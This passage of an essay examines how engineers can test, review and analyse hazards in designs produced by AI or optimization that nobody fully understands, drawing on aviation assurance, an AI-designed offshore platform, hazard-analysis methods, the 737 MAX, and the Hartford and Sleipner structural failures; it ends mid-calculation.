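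Both papers are about software for systems such as airliners, but the same arithmetic limits what testing can show about ordinary products that sell in large numbers. If ten million homes each run a water heater for an hour a day, the heaters run for 3.65 billion hours a year. A manufacturer could run 1,000 heaters continuously for about four months, for a total of three million hours. If nobody got hurt, the injury rate could still plausibly be as high as one per million hours, which would mean 3,650 injuries a year in those homes. Lowering that maximum to about four injuries a year would take three billion hours of injury-free testing.

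A reviewer could check for scalding much faster with a thermometer. Doctors know how quickly water at 60 °C burns skin, so if she measures 61 °C at the tap, she can reject the heater without waiting for an injury. She doesn't need to know why the exchanger transfers heat so well. Behavior can therefore be good evidence about an untraceable design when somebody has named the hazard and can measure it directly. The impossible test times apply to harms that nobody has named, because reviewers can detect those only when someone is injured.

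### Judging the work behind the design

Aviation regulators faced this problem long before anyone proposed AI designers, because modern airplanes depend on software that nobody can test exhaustively. They distinguish failures from errors. A pump fails when it wears out, and engineers can measure how often that happens. An error is a mistake in the requirements, the design or its implementation, and every copy of the product has it from the first day. The water heater without a mixing valve has an error in its requirements, so a second identical heater would not be a useful backup.

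According to the FAA, developers traditionally found errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, which can still work for simple systems. A complex system may have too many states to test, or developers may be unable to determine them all. The FAA then accepts development assurance, which consists of planned actions that give confidence that developers found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. These actions must be more rigorous when the possible effects are worse.

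Developers of airborne software who follow DO-178C, the industry standard, write down what the program must do and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to repeat many of the checks. The developers also measure which parts of the code ran during the tests. If some code never ran, they have to explain why it is there, add a missing requirement or remove it. This coverage check is one of the few established ways to search for behavior that nobody asked for.

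If an unexplained piece of a program might do something unwanted, a reviewer can ask the programmer what it is for. This check is much harder to apply to the radio-frequency chips from Princeton and the University of Southern California. Their engineers can link the whole metal pattern to a target for the signal, but they can't link each pixel to a purpose. Nobody can explain what an individual pixel is for when software flipped it because the change raised the design's score.

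Development assurance also doesn't prove that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has been able to measure what failure rate a careful process produces, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Regulators rely on development assurance because it finds many errors and because airplanes developed this way have a good record in service. Neither reason necessarily applies to a design that no human team worked out.

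Developers already use software to write other software, and aviation standards cover this through tool qualification. A tool needs qualification when it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. A program that generates flight code could put an error into the airplane, so for the most critical systems its developers have to build it about as carefully as the flight code. A testing tool can only miss an error, and its requirements are usually lighter.

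An AI designer fits poorly into this scheme. To qualify it, its developers would have to state what it must do and show how its parts do it. Developers can do that for a conventional code generator, but a large neural network gets its behavior from training, and no line of its code corresponds to a rule about heat exchangers. The manufacturer could leave the tool unqualified and verify every design it produces, but that would not find the missing requirement for a mixing valve.

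Development assurance also examines how people developed a design. For example, an assessor reads why the team chose two pumps, who objected and what changed as a result. An AI-generated design may arrive without this history. The system could keep a complete log of its search, perhaps a better one than any human team would keep, but a log of 250,000 rejected candidates doesn't contain the reasons a person would have given.

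People can still supply some of what is missing. The FAA expects developers to validate that the requirements are complete and correct. Before the AI starts designing, a manufacturer could give that job to people who know about burns, bacteria and small children. This validation is probably the most useful part of development assurance here. It would find hazards that experienced people can anticipate from the product's function, but not those that arise from an unfamiliar working principle.

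The FAA is revising its rules for airliners, but apparently not to address AI-generated designs. It published its proposal, "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization", on June 26, 2026 (FAA, 2026). According to the abstract, the changes would reduce the number of exemptions, special conditions and findings of equivalent safety that manufacturers need. Special conditions are rules the agency writes for a particular product with novel features. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists changes to emergency exits, lavatory fire protection, oxygen outlets and propeller control levers, among other things. Neither the abstract nor AVweb's list mentions AI-generated designs. An airliner part designed by AI might therefore need its own special conditions, and the FAA would have to decide what to require.

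### A wind turbine platform with a certificate

Outside aviation, an AI-generated design has already passed a formal review. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model turned written requirements into specifications and ran the engineering software. One program removed material the structure didn't need, another adjusted the dimensions of the steel members, and a simulator checked the result in wind and waves. When a simulation crashed or a design exceeded a limit, the system chose a correction and tried again.

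The researchers compared the result with TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years for a turbine of the same size. The AI's design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278, which saves about 450 tonnes over the whole foundation. Its estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower.

The China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical standards, then reviewed the design. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The system had kept its logs and simulation input files, so the team could trace each question to the relevant calculation. These records supply some of the missing history, at least for what the system computed.

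The society granted approval in principle, which means that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules at that level. This doesn't replace detailed design review, inspection during fabrication or final approval. Yu and colleagues also revised the AI's original design in response to the experts before the society approved it. Physical tests of breaking waves and other violent local forces are still to come.

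The society also did not approve the foundation by its behavior alone. The system started from an existing reference platform and designed a floating structure of a familiar type, so the experts could ask how loads travel through it and what keeps it in place. The system also draws heavily on human knowledge, since it runs on a language model and works within codes that people wrote after long experience with ships and platforms. The case is encouraging because it shows that experts can review an AI's design when they understand it, but it doesn't settle much about designs they don't understand.

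Yu and colleagues make a bolder claim about the system's automated reviewer, which decides when a candidate is good enough to submit. It scores capacity, steel per megawatt, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, and combines them as

S = 0.15·capacity + 0.30·steel + 0.25·cost + 0.15·construction + 0.15·fatigue

A candidate design needs at least 85 points overall and at least 60 on each measure. The winning design scored 91. The researchers calibrated the scores on 11 real floating wind projects and compared them with scores they produced by applying published engineering rules to the same projects. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers call the threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

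The evidence for that is weak. If the correlation rests on 11 projects, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had passed independent review, so most of those projects would have failed it. Steel and cost make up 55% of the score, but a heavy, expensive platform can be safe, so the threshold seems to favor economical designs more than certifiable ones.

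Only the best candidate went to the society, so nobody knows how the experts would have judged the others. One success proves little. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for a single trial, but the exact formula for the zero-failure bound gives p = 0.95. Even if the society would reject 95% of the designs that pass the automated reviewer, the first one had a 5% chance of being accepted. Yu and colleagues nevertheless expect the system to explore thousands of new candidates and rely on the automated reviewer for routine decisions.

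None of the five measures is about harm to people. Fatigue life comes closest, because a cracked platform is dangerous to anyone on it. An additional filter checks whether workers can inspect the structure and whether it has backup load paths. But technicians will have to climb onto the platform from a moving boat, and a design that made the climb more dangerous could still score 91.

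## How can hazards be analyzed when the working principle is unknown?

Technicians who climb onto an AI-designed wind turbine platform depend on someone having considered the dangers of the climb. Engineers look for such dangers using hazard analysis, a family of methods for searching a design step by step for ways it could hurt people. These methods differ in how much engineers must know about how the design works.

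Suppose an AI has designed the water heater's exchanger as a single printed block of metal. A scan shows every channel inside it, and tests confirm that it transfers 24 kilowatts, but nobody can say why the channels branch and rejoin as they do.

### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Analysts list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then trace the effects of each failure on the rest of the system and on people. In one row for the water heater, they might write that the temperature sensor reads 10 °C too low, so the controller turns up the burner and the water scalds someone. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

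This works for the sensor because everyone knows its job. Analysts can also name some failures of the printed block as a whole, such as a wall cracking and letting the hot fluid into the tap water. To go further, they would have to know what happens when each channel clogs. They can't reason this out, but they could simulate it, and a block with 1,000 channels would need 1,000 simulations for single, complete blockages alone. The simulations would produce temperatures and pressures, and someone would still have to know which of them hurt people. The scald that happens when someone turns the tap down would not appear in any row, because no part has failed.

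Fault tree analysis works from the top down. Analysts pick a harmful event, such as scalding water reaching a bather, and ask what could directly cause it. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough and with "and" if all of them must occur, and repeat this until they reach events whose probabilities they know. Suppose the heater has a mixing valve, so a scald requires both overheated water and a failed valve. For small probabilities,

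P(scald) ≈ [P(C) + P(X)] · P(V)

where C means that the controller fails to turn down the burner when the flow drops, X that something inside the block overheats the water, and V that the valve fails. If C has a 2% chance of happening in a year and V a 1% chance, and X never happens, one heater in 5,000 scalds someone each year. If X has a 10% chance, the figure is about one in 830. Nobody can estimate X by following causes through channels that nobody understands, so that branch of the tree ends in a guess. Multiplying by P(V) also assumes independence, and limescale could clog the block and jam the valve in the same house.

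### Following flows and commands

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP (hazard and operability study) as a structured, team-based brainstorming technique from the 1960s. The team picks points in a system and states the intended flow, temperature, pressure and composition at each. It then combines these quantities with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as" to describe possible deviations, and looks for the causes and consequences of each.

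The team can do this at the block's four pipe connections without knowing anything about the channels. "Less flow" on the water side leads to the scald. "No flow" leads to another hazard. If a liter of water at 49 °C stood still in the block while 24 kilowatts of heat kept entering it, the water would warm by nearly 6 °C a second and reach boiling point in about nine seconds. The team would then ask where the steam goes. For "as well as", they would ask what else is in the water, such as dissolved metal. Inside the block, though, nobody has stated an intended flow for each channel. A simulation can predict the flow, but the team can't tell which departures from that prediction matter.

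Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, is about control. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives the reasoning behind it. In complex systems, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions among components that each work as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. They then consider four ways in which a command could be unsafe:

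- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long

Analysts look for a cause of each unsafe command. For human operators, the causes the mammography paper lists are missing or unclear feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and faulty instructions.

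In the water heater, the burner's controller gives an unsafe command if it keeps the burner at full power after the flow drops. The bather is also a controller, and may turn down the hot tap when the water is too hot, which seems sensible but makes the water in that pipe hotter. STPA can find this without any information about the channels, because it models only how the block's output temperature responds to flow and heat, which a laboratory can measure. It is less useful for dissolved metal, because no controller commands the wall to dissolve. Analysts can include contamination in their list of losses, but only if they think of it themselves.

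Researchers have compared some of these methods on the same system. Leveson and John Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that STPA found the causes that older methods found, plus others that involved software or no failure. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to a collision avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Fair comparisons are difficult because the analysts' experience may matter more than the method, and anyone who analyzes a system twice learns from the first attempt. The choice of method probably matters more for an untraceable design, since an experienced team can't use knowledge of the mechanism to fill in what FMEA omits.

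### What crosses the boundary

Energy and barrier analysis starts from the people who could get hurt. A person can be burned only if heat reaches them, or poisoned only if a substance does. Analysts list every form of energy and every harmful substance in the system, identify who could be exposed, and trace each path from the hazard to those people. Along each path they look for barriers, such as a wall, a valve, a safe distance or a warning, and consider how each could fail or be missing. They do this for every stage of the product's life, including when it is not in use.

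For the printed exchanger, analysts can draw the boundary around the whole block and treat the channels as unknown.

| What crosses the boundary | Whom it can reach | A check that doesn't depend on understanding the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Bathers, anyone who touches the casing | Measure the outlet water at every flow rate and just after a restart |
| Pressure and steam | People near the heater | Stop the flow with the burner on, behind a shield |
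| Chemicals | People who drink or cook with the water | Leave water in the block overnight and analyze it |
| Organisms | People who breathe in shower spray | Run the heater like a household for weeks and test for bacteria |
| Noise | People in the next room | Record the sound across all flow rates |
| Waste | Factory, repair and recycling workers | Test leftover metal powder, used descaling acid and scrap |

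Six kinds of crossing and six life-cycle stages (manufacture, installation, use, standing idle, cleaning and disposal) make 36 combinations, which a small team could work through in a few days.

The checks can be precise. Suppose the block's channels have two square meters of copper surface touching the water, and the metal dissolves evenly by one thousandth of a millimeter a year, releasing about 18 grams of copper. A household that uses 100 liters of hot water a day would receive an average of about 0.5 milligrams per liter, well below the US action level for copper in drinking water, 1.3 milligrams per liter. But if the block holds one liter overnight, eight hours of dissolving would put about 16 milligrams into that liter, about twelve times the action level. The water might not be able to dissolve that much, so someone has to measure the actual concentration. The analysts need to know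 the area of the channels and how long the water stays in them, but they don't need to know why the channels have that shape.

These checks are still less certain when engineers don't understand the block, because they cover only the conditions that someone tests. The exchanger might work well for five years and then send out bursts of hot water once a little limescale has built up, just as Thompson's evolved circuit became unreliable outside the temperatures it had evolved in. Engineers who understood the channels might predict this, but without that understanding they could only age some blocks artificially and keep measuring.

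### Help from language models

A language model is trained on accounts of far more accidents than any review team has read about, so it could suggest entries for such a list. Researchers have tried this with most of the methods above. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, cites work on FMEA in radiation oncology, on machinery and on automated driving. A 2025 study cited in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) examines whether such models can perform HAZOP without human intervention. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early test, found that ChatGPT was too unreliable to perform STPA alone, though it might do better than human experts in a carefully designed process. Today's models are much more capable, so they may now be reliable enough to perform STPA alone.

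Such tests can make a model look more capable than it is. If researchers ask it to analyze a system that caused a famous accident, it may reproduce the investigation's published findings. For untraceable designs, a better test would use unfamiliar objects with hazards that experts have confirmed but not yet published.

The software around the model can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI hazard analysis tool and finds, for example, that the tool could send out a report with unresolved validation errors, or that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. If the water heater's description said "closed heating circuit" instead of "drinking water", the analysis could leave out every question about contamination, and the report might still look complete.

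In *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, an opinion piece about chemical plants, Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) recommend that every change an AI proposes come with a record of which checks ran and which did not. For hazard analysis, such a record could expose these gaps by listing all 36 combinations, including those that nobody examined. They also warn that an error in a shared template could spread to many designs at once.

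### A hazard that Boeing had named

Finding a hazard is only useful if analysts judge it correctly. Boeing identified the danger in the 737 MAX years before two crashes killed 346 people, but underestimated it because of what the company assumed about pilots.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A single sensor measuring the angle could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Insurance Journal (2020), citing a federal review, reports that Boeing also allowed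 it to move the stabilizer more than four times as far.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, Boeing's analysts classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two classes below catastrophic. They had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But they did not simulate the broken sensor behind such an activation, which would also have shaken the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots on the accident flights therefore faced several confusing problems at once, rather than the single clear one in the simulator.

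The classification rested on the assumption that pilots would recognize the movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill. Federal guidance allowed this assumption and presumed that pilots would complete the response to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. An international panel of regulators later found no studies to support the guidance.

Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an engineer's November 2012 email about simulator tests. One pilot had reacted in about four seconds, while another had taken more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the classification, because some pilots might not recognize the problem in time. Boeing mentioned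 the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of telling the FAA.

Other employees asked about the sensor, including one who asked in December 2015 whether a single failure could trigger MCAS. When the question came up again in June 2016, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a separate Boeing analysis that rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as internal and did not submit it to the FAA either.

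On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered it until the final few times. All 189 people aboard died. A different crew had met the same fault on the airplane's previous flight. After several activations, their captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and the flight landed safely. So the expected response could work, but pilots did not reliably make it.

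### The forecast between the crashes

On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The directive did not mention MCAS. The agency's administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency.

In December the FAA estimated the remaining risk, assuming that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency estimated that without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 airplanes could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the directive in place. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

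A rough calculation suggests why waiting might have seemed acceptable. If each of the 4,800 airplanes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 airplane-years. A fleet of 387, its size by March, would fly about 220 airplane-years between early December and July, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2%.

But the estimate depends directly on the share of crews that respond wrongly. Two crews had already faced the faulty sensor, and one of them had crashed. If only one crew in 100 responds wrongly, the chance of at least one failure in two cases is about 2%. Two cases are a very small sample, and investigators were looking at them only because of the crash. Still, if half of all crews responded wrongly, the expected number of crashes before July would be 50 times as high as with one in 100, or slightly more than one.

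On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. All 157 people aboard died. The crew had apparently cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the procedure required, but by then the nose was so heavy that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Power seems to have been restored shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

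HSToday reports that federal inspectors found the FAA's actions after the crashes consistent with its risk assessment process, but wanted the agency to improve that process. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), the inspectors also said the agency lacked quantifiable data on human factors. More careful calculations would have helped little without measurements of how crews respond to a broken sensor and the alarms it triggers.

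Boeing's corrections reduced the need for such data. The FAA (2020) describes new software that compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once per event, and leaves pilots enough control to counter it. A wider review found an extremely unlikely computer failure that pilots would have had to catch in time, so Boeing added a monitor that automatically shuts down the faulty command. The FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failures and how quickly pilots respond to them.

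The water heater's analysts could make the same mistake as Boeing's. They might identify scalding as a hazard but rate it minor because they assume a bather will jump out of the way within a second or two. Most adults would, but babies and some elderly people can't. The analysts should either test the assumption with realistic users or, as Boeing eventually did, change the design so that safety doesn't depend on a quick reaction.

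### Harms that nobody has thought of

Every method here relies on a list of known harms. FMEA teams decide which effects matter, fault trees begin with a harmful event, and STPA begins with losses. In energy and barrier analysis, somebody has to know that a substance is harmful before looking for ways it could reach a person.

Before 1977, a careful analyst could have examined a water heater or shower without mentioning *Legionella*, a bacterium that grows in warm water and infects people who breathe in droplets of that water. In 1976 it caused a pneumonia that killed about 30 people after an American Legion convention at a Philadelphia hotel. Investigators did not identify the bacterium until January 1977.

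A defender of boundary lists could reply that the analyst didn't need the name. Only matter and energy can cross the boundary of a physical object, and they come in a limited number of forms, so "organisms" could have been on the list in 1975. Such a list also doesn't depend on how a design works, so a manufacturer that has written one for a water heater can use it for every exchanger an AI proposes. If someone discovers a new harm, one added line covers all later designs. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly notes that analysts can often save effort by reusing parts of an STPA.

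I find this reply largely convincing for objects like the exchanger, so boundary lists are the best place to start with an untraceable design. But even when the list of categories is short, checking each one can take a great deal of work. *Legionella* does not grow on ordinary laboratory cultures, so an analyst who had tested for organisms in 1975 would probably have found nothing and declared the water clean. "Chemicals" covers millions of substances, most of which nobody has tested thoroughly.

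Boundary lists are also less useful when the harm comes from how people depend on a design. In the transit plan, for example, the last bus leaves early, which could strand a night-shift nurse at a station. The timetable gives off no heat, poison or noise, so a list of what crosses its boundary would be empty.

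## How far can simulation be trusted for an unfamiliar design?

An analyst with a list of what can cross the water heater's boundary could run many of the checks on a computer before anyone prints the exchanger. She could simulate turning down the tap in small steps, stopping the flow with the burner on, or coating the channels with limescale, without risk of burning anyone. She would then have to decide how far to trust the results.

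### Where the errors come from

Software divides the exchanger's metal and water into small cells and solves an approximate version of the equations of heat and flow, because it can't solve them at every point. The gap between this answer and the exact solution is numerical error. It usually shrinks as the cells get smaller, so engineers estimate it by refining the grid and seeing how much the answer changes. They also test the software on problems with known exact solutions, such as Machine Design's example of a cantilever beam.

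Input uncertainty comes from numbers that engineers must supply but don't know exactly, such as the roughness of a printed channel. They can vary these numbers and repeat the run. Model-form error comes from equations that omit something or describe it badly, so it would remain even with exact arithmetic and perfect inputs. For example, if the equations leave out the minerals in the water, the simulation won't predict limescale, however fine the grid.

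To find model-form error, engineers have to compare the simulation with reality. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, or ASME, has a standard for doing this with fluid flow and heat transfer, called V&V 20. Engineers subtract a measurement D from the simulated value S, then combine the uncertainties from the numerical method, the inputs and the measurement:

E = S − D

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

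The model-form error probably lies between E − u and E + u. Suppose a laboratory measures 24 kilowatts of heat transfer and the simulation predicts 25.9, so E, the difference between them, is about 8%. If the uncertainties are 1% for the numerical method, 2% for the inputs and 2% for the measurement, the combined uncertainty u is 3%. The equations probably overstate the heat transfer by between 5% and 11%, and the engineers can look for the reason.

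An 8% difference between a prediction and a measurement can fall within their combined uncertainty. In a worked example by ASME (2026), a model predicts that a projectile will fly 86.61 meters, and it actually flies 80.26. The standard deviations are 6.52 meters for the model and 2.01 for the measurement. Combining them and doubling the result, for roughly 95% confidence, gives 13.6 meters, so the error from the model's equations (the model-form error) could be anything from −7 to +20 meters. ASME treats the difference as a sign that the physics is imperfect, but the range includes zero, so the equations could also be fine.

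V&V 20 handles one quantity at a time, according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories. A simulation's good match with measured heat transfer therefore doesn't show that it predicts pressure drop correctly, let alone the temperature at a point where nobody measured it.

### Beyond the measurements

The range of 5% to 11% holds only for the conditions in which the laboratory took its measurements. A simulation's validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. If they tested clean exchangers at 6 to 12 liters a minute, an exchanger coated with scale and running at 3 liters a minute is outside that domain. According to ASME (2025), a model's predictive capability depends partly on where its intended use lies relative to this domain. Toxicity models have a similar limit, called the applicability domain.

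Engineers can estimate a simulation's error between tested conditions by fitting a curve to the errors they measured. They need a physical reason to think the curve continues beyond those conditions.

An unfamiliar design tends to fall outside the validation domain because people can measure only what they have built. If an AI's exchanger beats every known one, it probably uses shapes or conditions that nobody has tested. Optimization adds to the problem by favoring designs whose performance the simulation overestimates.

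With many parameters, a new design almost always ends up outside. Suppose each of d independent parameters has a 95% chance of lying within the range that earlier tests covered. The chance that all of them do is

0.95ᵈ

which is 60% for 10 parameters and 0.6% for 100. Even a design inside every range may combine the values in a new way. Testing just one high and one low value of each of 20 parameters, in every combination, would take more than a million experiments, and an exchanger with 1,000 channels has far more than 20 parameters.

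This count is too pessimistic for a simulation that solves physical equations. Most details of a channel's shape hardly matter to the flow. Much depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Engineers routinely test a bend and a junction at the right Reynolds numbers, then use the equations to predict the flow in a combined shape that nobody has built, and the predictions are usually right.

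But somebody has to know which effects to check. Krenn's team left familiar physics out of its detector search, and Thompson's evolved circuit depends on an unknown effect that nobody could have listed. Engineers who don't understand how a design works have less reason to believe that their tests of bends and junctions covered the effects it depends on.

### When a model has only seen examples

A learned surrogate, like those engineers use for inverse design, estimates its answers from examples instead of solving the equations, so nothing in its method ensures that it will be accurate for a shape unlike those examples.

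Flow in a smooth, round pipe shows how large the error can be. The pressure loss is proportional to a friction factor f, which depends on the Reynolds number Re. For slow, orderly flow,

f = 64 / Re

and for turbulent flow, over a wide range,

f ≈ 0.316 / Re^0.25

Suppose a surrogate is trained on exchangers with hundreds of narrow channels, where the flow is orderly and Re stays below 2,000. It could learn the first rule perfectly. If the AI then proposes a design with a few wide channels and an Re of 10,000, that rule gives a friction factor of 0.0064. The real one is about 0.032, so the surrogate would predict about a fifth of the true pressure loss. A neural network might not extrapolate by exactly this rule, but it would have no examples from which to learn the right one.

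The usual test of a surrogate would not reveal errors on unfamiliar shapes. Developers set aside some of their examples at random, train on the rest and report the error on the examples they set aside. Since both sets contain the same kinds of shapes, a low error shows only that the surrogate can interpolate. Developers could learn more by excluding a whole family of shapes from training, such as every heat exchanger with wide channels, and testing on that family, although this still covers only families that somebody has already thought to simulate.

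Engineers can guard against some errors by rejecting any prediction in which the heat leaving the hot fluid doesn't equal the heat entering the water. They can also run the full simulation on the best candidates, as Karahan and colleagues did with their chips. But if the examples left out limescale, the full simulation probably does too.

### How much evidence a decision needs

The main frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility start with the decision it will inform. Under ASME's V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, engineers write down the question they want to answer and how they will use the result. They then judge the risk by how much the simulation influences the decision and how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

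Suppose a company uses a simulation to choose which of ten stents to test in the laboratory. The simulation has little influence on safety, because the laboratory test would probably expose a bad choice. If the company wants to skip that test, it needs much stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate, such as results from finer grids, more measurements to compare them with, and closer agreement between the two.

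V&V 40 allows predictions outside the validation domain if engineers can argue that their tests are still relevant to the intended use. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which draws on V&V 40, expects a similar argument from manufacturers. The FDA guidance applies to physics-based and mechanistic models. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes.

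The FDA has proposed guidance on AI models for drugs and biological products, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process that ties the evidence for a model to its risk in a specific use. The data used to test the model should represent that use. If the evidence falls short, the company can add other evidence, strengthen the validation, add safeguards, change the model or narrow its use.

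This guidance apparently remains a draft. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, called it a draft that February, and in June the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it under its original date, January 2025. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover an AI that proposes new molecules. A neural network that estimates the strain in a stent without solving any equations falls outside both documents.

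NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers the agency's own work. It grades evidence from 0, for insufficient, to 4, according to the software company Validas. The top grade for validation requires all of a model's outputs to compare favorably with data from the real system across its full range of operation, so a model of a new design cannot earn it until the design is built. Engineers who use a model beyond its stated limits must tell decision-makers when they report the results.

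So all four frameworks permit extrapolation if somebody justifies it, usually by arguing that the same physics governs both the tests and the new design. An engineer can make that argument for a conventional design, but for an untraceable one it is partly a guess. ESRD, which sells simulation software, adds that a model can comply with the ASME and NASA standards without anyone knowing how large its error is for the decision at hand. The criticism is fair, though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

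### A roof that sagged twice as far as predicted

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum in Connecticut collapsed five years after measurements disagreed with the computer analysis of its design. The roof was a lattice of steel bars, 300 by 360 feet, on four pylons. The design had several unusual features to save money, so the engineers checked it with what ASCE (2020) calls state-of-the-art software.

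Workers assembled the lattice on the ground, where an inspection agency found that some joints had moved more than expected. The agency told the engineers, who did nothing. Martin and Delatte (2001) report in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* that after jacks had lifted the lattice into place, its measured deflection was twice the computed one, even before workers added the roof deck. In the terms of V&V 20, which came much later, E was −50% of the measured value, far more than a measuring error could explain. The engineers said that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

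There were other signs. The lattice had sagged so much that the panels for the outside of the roof didn't fit. The project manager told the subcontractor to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so the subcontractor cut some of the supports and remade others. A year after the roof was finished, a citizen told the engineers that the sag looked unsafe, and they assured the city that everything was fine.

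The roof collapsed under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on January 18, 1978, a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had left, and nobody was hurt.

Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, found that the computer model contained only the main bars and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. It left out the intermediate bars, so it could not show that they braced the top layer badly. The outer bars of that layer should have had a brace every 15 feet but effectively had one only every 30. A slender bar under compression buckles at a load of about

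P = π²·Y·I / L²

where Y is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the distance between braces. Doubling L cuts the load that the bar can take to a quarter. The investigators calculated that the outer bars on the east and west sides were overloaded by 852%.

The engineers had also entered the wrong weight for the lattice, 18 pounds per square foot instead of 23. But the total load that morning was 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, and the roof should have been able to hold at least 140. Correcting the weight alone would not have saved the roof, because the main fault was in the form of the model.

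The investigators disagreed about how the roof failed. A second firm thought that the bars had twisted before they bowed sideways, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed the weld that held the scoreboard. The engineers who had designed the roof also disputed the Zetlin findings. But engineers could have known in 1973 that the model did not describe the roof, even without knowing how the roof would fail. Reviewers could use the same kind of evidence on an untraceable design.

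### A platform wall and a hand calculation

At Hartford the model left out parts of the structure. The model of the Sleipner A gas platform included the part that failed but gave the wrong force in it. The platform's concrete base was 110 meters high and consisted of 24 large cells with small triangular spaces between them. Seawater filled these spaces and pressed on their walls.

On August 23, 1991, a crew was lowering the base of the Sleipner platform into a Norwegian fjord so that its deck could be attached. About 5 meters short of the planned depth, a wall cracked. The 22 people on board escaped before the base sank 18 minutes later and imploded on the way down. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000). Within two months, Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company that had ordered the platform, attributed the accident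 to design errors (Oil & Gas Journal, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, 1991).

One of the two errors that coincided was in the computer model. The designers had divided the structure into blocks for the analysis, and some blocks near the ends of the walls were badly shaped, so the analysis underestimated the shear force there. Shear force pushes one part of the wall to slide past the next. Gudmestad (2019), in *Management of Challenges During the Construction of Offshore Facilities*, puts the underestimate at 47%, while Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, gives 43%. The real force was therefore almost twice the calculated one.

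The second error was in the formula for the wall's strength, which came from the Norwegian concrete code. The formula implied that the wall would fail under 120 meters of water. The wall needed to hold 70 meters safely, or 105 with the usual safety factor, but it failed at about 65.

An engineer could have found the shear force by hand. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) shows that water pressing evenly on a wall of width L puts half of its force on each end:

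V = p·L / 2

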